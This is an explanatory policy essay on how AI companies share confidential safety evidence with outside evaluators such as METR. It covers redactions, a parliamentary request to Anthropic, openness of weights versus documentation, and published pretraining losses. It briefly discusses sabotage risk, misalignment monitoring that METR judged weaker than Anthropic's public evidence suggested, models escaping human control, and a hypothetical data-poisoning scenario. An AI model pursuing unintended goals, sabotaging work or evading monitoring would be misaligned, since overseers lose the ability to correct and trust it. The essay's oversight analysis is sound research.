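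A developer could still argue that white-box access is not "appropriate" when black-box tests would answer the question, much as Google did when lobbying in 2021. The Commission must state the purpose of a request and the reasons for it, so it would need to identify a risk that queries can't measure. A hidden loyalty would probably qualify.

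## Redacted risk reports and outside evaluators, 2025 to 2026

While European regulators were still waiting for the power to inspect models, a few AI companies began showing confidential safety evidence to outside evaluators they chose. The evaluators publish their opinions of this evidence, which the public can't see. Most of the public record comes from METR, the nonprofit that read OpenAI's raw reasoning traces, and especially from its work with Anthropic between August 2025 and November 2026.

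### How the arrangement works

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions of their own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the two organisations handled the secrets in it:

1. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team a full draft, along with the redactions it planned and the text it would put in their place.
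2. METR asked for more evidence. Anthropic answered in writing and in calls, and also shared an internal review of the report.
3. Both sides revised their documents several times.
4. Anthropic checked METR's review for confidential information, as their nondisclosure agreement allowed, and made no changes.
5. METR issued the review on 28 October, including its opinion of the redactions.

In later reports METR condensed that opinion into a redaction statement, a short note from the reviewer stating whether the company removed anything and whether the removal affected the findings. In 2025 Anthropic asked for more detail. METR had to describe the general scope of the redactions and judge whether the company had good reasons for them, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the missing text was material to METR's disagreements with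 the report.

METR found the redactions fairly small. They covered technical details of data filtering and model training, differences between model generations, and the state of Anthropic's internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the text was intact. Anthropic's reasons were to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the redacted passages fit those reasons and thought publishing them would have done little for safety.

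Readers still had to take one important step of the argument on trust. Anthropic had to rule out the possibility that Opus 4 was dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It relied partly on an estimate of effective compute, the amount of computing that would give the same performance if training methods had stayed the same. Effective compute rises when a company uses more chips or finds better methods, so rivals could use the estimate to learn how quickly Anthropic was improving. Anthropic redacted the number and, after METR recommended a summary, told readers that it had given METR an estimate. METR thought the redaction was appropriate, even though the number affected its assessment, but it could not directly verify Anthropic's calculation.

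Through its private questions, METR also uncovered a mistake unrelated to redactions. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' reasoning traces. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to check the company's answers with employees who had not seen them. By the time it finished, it had interviewed only one, whose account did not differ substantially.

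An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems listed earlier, so the process improved the report, but the public saw only the corrected argument and the remaining objections.

### Evidence that companies withhold without redacting it

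In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again received an unredacted version. It published separate reviews of the drafts dated 11 February and 3 March and explained how the two reviews differed. This partly solved the problem of corrections that readers never see.

In the next review, in May, METR (2026) assessed a section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether Claude could automate research and development (R&D). Some of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report.

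Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in this section. But according to METR's updated review, the section relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including the survey and its internal research tests. METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A reader who learned only that the report contained no redactions might have thought it was complete. A summary can omit the same information as a redaction without showing that anything is missing. California's SB 53 has the same weakness.

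Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026, and METR reviewed the part on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In its review, dated 20 October, METR's best guess was that the risk as of July had been low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

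Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, but they made the company look worse, so people who read only its report would have got too favourable a view. A redaction statement limited to whether the missing evidence was important would not have warned them. The reviewer also needs to state whether that evidence made the risk look higher or lower, which it can usually do without revealing a trade secret.

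### One report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, the May 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave the evaluator more control over the text. The companies provided access and information for an assessment covering 16 February to 16 March. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report using only information it was allowed to disclose. It sent the companies a draft one week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made small changes for accuracy or to add information.

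According to the redaction statement, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. METR decided what counted as important and acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. It also acknowledged that the companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. It did not mention each of these cuts because it did not think they affected the conclusions enough.

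METR said it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because it depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Dropping a claim that METR couldn't defend was good practice anyway. Avoiding comparisons is more harmful, because a company has less reason to improve if readers can't tell that its precautions are worse than a competitor's. The right to withdraw without the public learning of it also reduced the pressure to improve. If a fifth company had joined the pilot and left after reading an alarming private report, the published report would have been the same. METR concluded that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, though it considered the terms a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements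 that required companies to approve its reports.

Those older terms were still in use in September 2026, when METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Anthropic also supplied much of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, though METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the summary, but readers can't tell what the first draft contained.

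### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But on 13 October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two people familiar with the negotiations, who said the companies feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets.

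The public statements and the private negotiations may be consistent, because a company can let an evaluator reach its own conclusions and still redact the evidence for them. The evaluator then doesn't have to publish anything it doesn't believe, but readers cannot check whether its conclusions are right.

The hardest cases arise when the same fact matters to both a rival and a risk assessor. A third person told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Suppose a company has found a training method that makes its models improve much faster. An evaluator needs to know about the method to judge how soon those models might become dangerous, and a competitor would want to know about it because it speeds up progress.

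Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, an arrangement known as embedded evaluation, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see that information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

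METR had published its own approach the day before. When it later assessed Anthropic under those terms, the company could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that the company had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A company can still censor a report under these terms, and the only penalty is that readers will know.

Anthropic's update said that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates. But companies still choose their evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this raised doubts about independence. Companies might not invite back an evaluator that contests every redaction, and METR had already acknowledged this pressure in its report on the four companies.

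Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raised a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argued that it was too early to speak of auditing AI companies, because they do not make standardised claims about risk that someone could simply confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. The field cannot develop such standards without seeing the evidence.

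This is a good reason to doubt the comparison with financial auditing, which people often use to defend confidential access. An accountant's signature is useful because accountants broadly agree on what counts as income or debt. If two competent AI evaluators could read the same documents and disagree, one evaluator's signature is less useful, so there is more reason to publish the documents. But Cotra's argument doesn't require companies to publish everything. They could, for example, withhold the details of a training method and still publish the results that bear on its risks.

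### Clean teams and clean rooms

According to Reuters, the companies also feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Under one proposal, company employees would watch the evaluators work. Another proposal would bar anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at a second at the same time.

Rival companies that plan to merge face a similar problem. They need to study each other's prices and customers, but competition law limits what they can learn while they are still rivals. They often appoint a clean team, made up of outside advisers or employees with no role in the competing business. The team examines both companies' figures and reports only general conclusions. It may work in a clean room, a secured office or online store of documents from which nobody can take copies. The secured computer on which the authors' lawyers searched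 OpenAI's training data in *Tremblay* was much like a clean room.

METR already withholds some information from its own staff. According to METR (2026), only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns them not to confirm that they lack access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models they can access. METR also keeps a log of confidentiality slips and near misses.

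These measures should prevent most accidental disclosures, but an evaluator who has seen a compute figure may still remember it when working at another company. A rule against working at two companies at once would help, but it would require more evaluators, and people with the right skills are scarce. METR's largest assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Running the same study at four companies simultaneously would take about ten people, none of whom could compare what they had seen at different companies.

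Having employees watch the evaluators could do more harm. METR's 2025 review relied on private one-to-one interviews to find out whether staff agreed with their employer's answers, and an employee will probably speak less freely with a colleague in the room. A clean room is better for documents, because the company can control what leaves it without listening to what the evaluators ask.

METR also tells its staff to base their comments about AI companies on public information, and to avoid sweeping statements about a company's abilities except in official communications. This is sensible for an organisation that several competitors trust with their secrets. But if a company removes a finding from METR's official report, the public is unlikely to hear about it another way.

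### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

Evaluators also depend on a company's own employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported.

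The three disputed this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

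Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share or which channel to use. Outsiders can't judge how serious the breach was without knowing what the researchers told METR and what OpenAI had authorised them to tell it. If METR received the information under a duty of confidence, OpenAI probably did not lose a trade secret, as the reasoning in *Kewanee* suggests, but its staff could still have broken company policy.

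Whatever the facts, other employees now have a reason to be cautious when evaluators question them. A company that wants evaluators to learn as much as its staff know could reduce this caution by listing in writing what employees may discuss and promising not to punish honest answers within those limits.

### The November assessment of Anthropic

METR's most extensive work inside a company examined how much AI was speeding up AI research. If models help build their successors, each generation may arrive sooner, leaving regulators and safety researchers less time to respond. METR published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

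METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access unprecedented. The access included measurements from different stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one.

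Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. In Casper and colleagues' terms, METR had extensive outside-the-box access but did not examine the models' weights or activations.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence it could publish came from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number for each model. METR compared how fast that number rose in two periods:

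acceleration = growth per year since October 2025 ÷ growth per year before October 2025

If the index had risen by 10 points a year in the earlier period and by 19 points a year since, for example, the acceleration would be 1.9. Bot Mutiny gives the results:

| METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
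| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may have tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers did.

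METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the extra speed is simply split in that proportion, AI would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8, and other causes would account for the remaining 0.2. METR stressed that this guess was substantially uncertain, and thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

Confidential access gave the public a better estimate on an important question than outsiders could have made from released models. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump when the Mythos models appeared. He reports that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

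### What Anthropic removed

METR wrote in its redaction statement that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it redacted these passages because they could help other AI developers move faster.

METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It said that this table, or a note elsewhere in the text, covered every redaction important to its conclusions. That is more useful than a general statement that material is missing, because readers can see which parts of the argument they have to take on trust. But METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

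The redacted material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of something AI can't supply. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. That judgment may matter more for the future than the estimate of past speed, and readers can't check it. He took METR to be implying that the hidden evidence was stronger than the published benchmarks. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and suggested that the US Congress obtain the full version.

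METR wrote that much of the missing evidence had several reasonable interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. This weakens the case for trusting METR, because other experts might have weighed the same evidence differently. Cotra thought evidence should be public in this situation.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions combines a commercial motive with a plausible safety motive. Amodei had called on the industry in September to slow down, and a company that holds that view has good reason not to publish advice on going faster. Secrecy also protects the company's lead. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. The safety motive is a stronger reason to redact training methods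 than to redact METR's reasoning about bottlenecks, unless that reasoning would reveal the methods.

### One estimate in two versions

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much the wording of a public version can matter. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the public version described AI as making the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR also had the private version, which Brinsa compares with the public one:

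- The public version told readers that the acceleration was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2".
- In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".
- Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

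The public sentence was true of the central estimate, and Anthropic had some reason to think the real figure was lower. But "less than two" covers both 1.2 times the normal speed, at which a company makes about 14 months of progress in a year, and 1.97 times, at which it makes nearly 24. Readers could not tell which was closer to Anthropic's estimate, or that the company thought it might already have passed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

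Trade secrecy can't easily justify the difference. Competitors already knew from the public version that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly. They would have gained very little from learning that the estimate was about two, since the number doesn't reveal how to achieve the speedup. But the number was important for anyone assessing the risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

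The August and November figures are both close to two, but they measure slightly different things. In August Anthropic estimated how much AI assistance sped up its research. In November METR estimated how much faster the models were improving for any reason, and attributed only part of the speedup to AI.

This episode is also good evidence for letting an outsider read both versions. METR corrected a misleading impression without publishing Anthropic's data, and Anthropic's right to redact did not prevent the correction. But the correction came 12 weeks after the original report. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in those 12 weeks as it would previously have made in 24. A reviewer that received both versions before publication, as METR did in 2025, could have recommended the clearer wording before the report came out.

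### A parliamentary committee asks for the full report

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment. He asked for the unredacted report and the basis for the redactions.

On 4 December, Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) said that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers progress faster. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

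This was a notable concession, because Anthropic had invited METR so that an independent organisation could check its research. Anthropic's agreement with METR's conclusions doesn't make up for the evidence withheld from readers, because the two organisations are the only parties known to have seen it.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He acknowledged the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He also said that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

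Byrne's second request is much harder to refuse on the grounds White gave. White explained in her letter why rivals should not see the report, but the committee is not a rival. Anthropic had already shown the same information to METR without giving up its secrets.

Anthropic has some reason to treat a parliament differently from a contractor. It could not sue an MP who revealed the report's contents in a debate, because parliamentary privilege protects what members say there. Committees have also published confidential papers. In November 2018 a Commons committee made a visiting American businessman hand over internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and it published a selection the following month. Anthropic could limit the risk by letting the members and a technical adviser read the report in a secured room without taking copies. They could then judge whether the redactions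 concerned trade secrets and whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence.

As of 5 December there was no public sign of a reply from Anthropic to the second request.

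## Whether secrecy limits documents and internals in the same way

Byrne's committee asked Anthropic for a document. It did not ask to examine Claude's weights or activations, which METR had not examined either. Anthropic would have needed a different reason to refuse that request, because an expert can test a model on the company's own servers without taking a copy, while sharing a report discloses its contents. Commercial secrecy may therefore pose separate obstacles to obtaining documents and examining internals, and whether it does affects which remedies are likely to work.

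### The case for a single obstacle

A developer controls both its documents and its models, and gives much the same reason for withholding either. White wrote that the missing parts of METR's report could help other developers progress faster, and a copy of Claude's weights would certainly do the same. The usual remedy for both is to let a few outsiders examine the material in confidence. The authors' lawyers searched OpenAI's training data on a secured computer, which could just as easily have held a model.

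Publishing a model's weights also reveals some of what its documentation would cover, because anyone who downloads them can work out the model's size and architecture. A company that wants to keep its architecture secret therefore has to keep its weights secret too. In the 2025 transparency index by Wan and colleagues, the five developers with open-weight flagship models earned an average of 80% of the points for basic information about the model, while the eight with closed flagships averaged 12.5%.

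Most importantly, an evaluator could have complete white-box access to a model and still be able to publish very little. She has to write down what she learns from the model's activations before the public can use it, and the company may have the right to edit what she writes. Carlini's team worked out the width of two GPT-3.5 models by experiment, then left the numbers out of its paper at OpenAI's request. Anthropic's researchers left the units off some charts in their study of Claude 3 Sonnet.

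### The case for two

A company can protect its model's weights mostly through engineering, but the secrecy of a document depends almost entirely on its readers keeping their promise not to share what they learn. Weights are much harder to take. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and the company can run an outside evaluator's tests on its own machines and monitor how much data leaves them. The evaluator will probably still learn the model's architecture.

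Documents also have many more kinds of reader than internals do. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) points out that investors want to know about a company's financial risks, governments about its effects on society and the economy, civil society groups about its effects on people, and AI researchers about safety and security. Confidential access helps very few of these readers. If METR reads a list of training sources in a secured room, a newspaper still doesn't know whether the developer used its articles, and an investor still can't judge how likely the newspaper is to sue.

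Hardly anyone could interpret a model's activations, so most people would rely on a specialist's account even if the weights were public. They lose less when the specialist works in confidence, but they still lose something. Hall and colleagues describe how computer security came to rely on "many eyes", inviting strangers to look for weaknesses and publish what they find. They also cite security expert Bruce Schneier's caution that open code helps only if people study it. Researchers study open-weight models intensively, with a wider variety of methods than a few approved evaluators could use, and can repeat one another's experiments more freely.

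A company may keep its documents and its models' internals secret for the same commercial reasons, but the difference in how these secrets spread seems more important. Letting outsiders inspect a model on the company's own servers removes most of the commercial objection to white-box access. It does much less for documents, because they mainly exist to inform people who will never take part in an inspection.

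### Four combinations of weights and documents

If secrecy limited documents and internals in the same way, companies would tend to open both or close both. As a rough test, the table sorts all 13 companies in the 2025 index by whether outsiders could download their flagship model's weights and by their overall score out of 100. No company scored between 46 and 66, so that gap is a natural place to divide thin documentation from fuller documentation.

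| | Fuller documentation (66 or more) | Thin documentation (46 or less) |
|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | IBM (95), AI21 Labs (66) | DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26) |
| **Closed weights** | Writer (72) | Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), Mistral (18), Midjourney (14), xAI (14) |

The rows describe only the flagships the index assessed. IBM's Granite 3.3, AI21's Jamba 1.6, DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 were open-weight. The index classed Writer's Palmyra X5, xAI's Grok 3 and Midjourney V7 as available only through an API. Some companies release their other models differently. OpenAI, for instance, released two open-weight models in August 2025 but kept o3 closed.

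At least one company falls into each of the four combinations of open or closed weights and detailed or sparse documentation. The company Writer published its training compute and energy use while keeping its weights secret, so a developer that sells access to a closed model can still document it well. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba released their models' weights but disclosed little about what went into the models. A company can therefore keep either its weights or its documentation secret without having to keep the other secret.

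The overall score is a generous measure of documentation, however, because it includes matters such as usage policies. The scores for separate topics allow a stricter test:

- On how companies acquired their data, only IBM (100%), AI21 (92%) and Writer (58%) earned more than half the points, so nobody changes column.
- On compute, IBM and Writer earned 100%. AI21 earned only 22%, less than DeepSeek's 44%, and would move to the thin column.
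- On the properties of the data, such as its size and languages, IBM earned 100%, Writer 40% and AI21 nothing. IBM would be the only company with full documentation, and nobody would combine full documents with closed weights.

Openness and documentation go together to some extent. The five open developers averaged 50 points and the eight closed ones about 35, but IBM accounts for much of the gap. Without the highest-scoring company in each group, the averages are about 39 and 30. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness correlates with transparency but isn't sufficient for it.

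An occupied cell in the table shows that at least one company could adopt that combination, but not why it did. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not write reports for the index, so their low scores may partly reflect a lack of interest. Meta is better evidence of a deliberate choice, because it wrote a report and still scored 31. The table also doesn't show whether Writer's level of openness would be practical for a leading developer. Writer said its model cost about $7 million to $8 million, a small fraction of the cost of GPT-4.

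### What open weights and full documents each leave out

A researcher who downloads DeepSeek-R1 can record its activations, retrain it and search for inputs that make it fail. She may still be unable to tell whether its high score on a mathematics test came from reasoning or from training on the questions. She could compare how well the model predicts each question in its original wording and after rewording. If it predicts the original much better, the question was probably in its training data. But this wouldn't show whether DeepSeek trained on the test itself or on a web page that quoted it, and a question that appeared only once in the data may leave no measurable trace. Someone with the training data could find out by searching it.

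Palmyra X5 presents the opposite problem. There is no evidence that this has happened, but suppose someone had planted web pages that taught the model to recommend a particular supplier whenever a customer mentioned a certain product. Writer could accurately list every major source in its documents without mentioning the fault, because the company wouldn't know about it. Customers could find it only by asking about the right product. They also can't inspect the model to confirm that it is the one the documents describe.

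Outsiders can study both the internals and the training data of IBM's Granite. IBM earned every point for its data, including one for describing the data in enough detail for others to replicate it and one for giving a third party direct access to it. A researcher who finds a fault in Granite's activations therefore has a reasonable chance of tracing it to the text that caused it. Granite is not among the most capable models, though, so a fault in it is less likely to be dangerous.

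### Secrecy as a brake on rivals

Companies also defend secrecy on safety grounds, arguing that disclosure would speed up their rivals. If a developer with a 12-month lead published a training method that saved the next developer three months, the lead would shrink to nine months. The leader could then spend three fewer months on safety work before losing first place, and the follower would reach dangerous abilities sooner. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for removing passages from METR's November assessment.

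This argument depends on the leader using its lead to be more cautious. Secrecy slows only the other companies, and METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its own models about twice as fast as before. If the leader uses the extra months to pull further ahead, it benefits commercially but the public gets little additional safety.

Secrecy also has to delay rivals' discovery of the method long enough to matter. OpenAI withheld o1's training method and reasoning traces in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a model of similar ability four months later. We can't know how much sooner DeepSeek would have succeeded with OpenAI's method, or whether it learned anything from OpenAI's outputs. Still, the episode suggests that a secret method may protect a lead for months rather than years. A few months could be valuable when models are improving quickly, so this weakens the argument for secrecy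 but doesn't defeat it.

The case for secrecy is much stronger for training recipes than for test results, because a recipe directly helps rivals, while a result showing that a model cheats mostly helps people judge the risk. Publishing results can still do some harm. OpenAI's scores for o1 showed competitors that long written reasoning was worth pursuing, and a company that learns it has fallen behind may cut corners on safety to catch up.

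### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

In her September essay, Cotra doubted that anyone could yet audit AI companies. She also argued for what she called evidence transparency, meaning that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the data behind their conclusions, as scientists do, so that readers can form their own views.

One of her reasons directly contradicts the argument for slowing rivals. Cotra wants companies to learn from one another, because for safety standards to be shared, each company must know the others' practices in enough detail to copy them. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to exchange these details privately, so they learn mainly from what others publish. According to Cotra, researchers at AI companies already read rivals' risk reports for practical help with alignment training and monitoring, but generally don't find the detail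 they need.

She also wants scientists outside the companies to have a say in those standards. Like everyone else, they would suffer if people lost control of AI, but they have much less to gain than company staff from moving quickly. Publishing the evidence would let readers judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

Both arguments can be right about different facts. Learning how Anthropic catches misbehaving agents can help a rival make its own agents safer, but learning how Anthropic trains models more cheaply will mostly just speed up the rival's development. Some facts would do both. For example, a detailed account of how to train a model to be honest would probably reveal parts of the company's training system. At present, the company usually decides such cases.

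Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible, partly because investigators have limited time and companies redact intellectual property. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods in an appendix but did not include its prompts or code. Readers had to trust that METR was not lying about what it had seen, but Cotra didn't want them to have to trust METR's judgement as well.

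One compromise is to delay disclosure, as is done in computer security. Hall and colleagues describe coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the developer and publishes it later. A redaction in a risk report could likewise expire after a year, by which time rivals might know the method or no longer need it. The comparison isn't exact, because a developer can use the delay to repair a flaw, while a trade secret has nothing to repair. Year-old evidence would also come too late to influence the release of a model. But it would let other scientists check whether the evaluator had interpreted the evidence well, and companies would know in advance that this check was coming.

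### The training losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published

Late in 2026, two leading companies voluntarily published facts that had commercial value. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the pretraining losses of the company's models. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and behave as an assistant. Pachocki reported the average loss per token, also called log-perplexity:

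log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens of a test text. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that the text came from OpenAI's internal source code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and the model at 0.76 about 47%.

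Pachocki wanted developers to use this and other measurements to agree on limits that none of them would cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. That seems sensible, because a competitor learns from a loss figure how good OpenAI's pretraining is, but not which data or methods produced it.

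Two days later, three outsiders, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), used the figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. This is a narrower measure than the one METR used at Anthropic, and it doesn't show that OpenAI's research is going seven times faster. But any reader could repeat the calculation, while readers can't check most of the evidence behind the Anthropic estimate.

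Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore seems to have come from later stages of training. He also reported that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, worried that the recent acceleration might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI admitted its test text was small. People could raise such doubts because OpenAI published the figures, but they couldn't resolve them without the test text.

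### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that laboratories rarely share such data and welcomed OpenAI's decision, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them: loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, companies can shift the number by changing how they train or test, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Several OpenAI models illustrate the first problem.

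| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Anyone who saw only the losses of these four models would have ranked them badly. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored 12 points below o3.

The two companies' figures are also not directly comparable. Each measured its models on its own code, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a line of code equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one divides the line into 15 tokens and the other into 20, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6, so the second looks better even though they predict the line equally well. Companies could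 avoid this by using the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters. An outside evaluator could choose that text and keep it secret so that nobody trained on it, and the companies would not have to reveal anything about their methods.

Researchers can measure an open-weight model's loss themselves, without waiting for a company to publish it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied such models using several kinds of text. He estimated that among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models. A limit on loss might therefore only halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov was unsure whether his result applied to closed models. Outsiders can't easily check, because they don't have the weights and many interfaces no longer return the probabilities needed to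 calculate a loss. They often have to rely on the company to disclose the loss in a document it may not publish.

Anthropic published its curve 12 days after OpenAI did. Disclosure puts a company at a commercial disadvantage partly when no other company discloses, so it may be easier to get companies to exchange figures than to get each one to disclose alone. Companies further behind would still learn something without giving anything in return.

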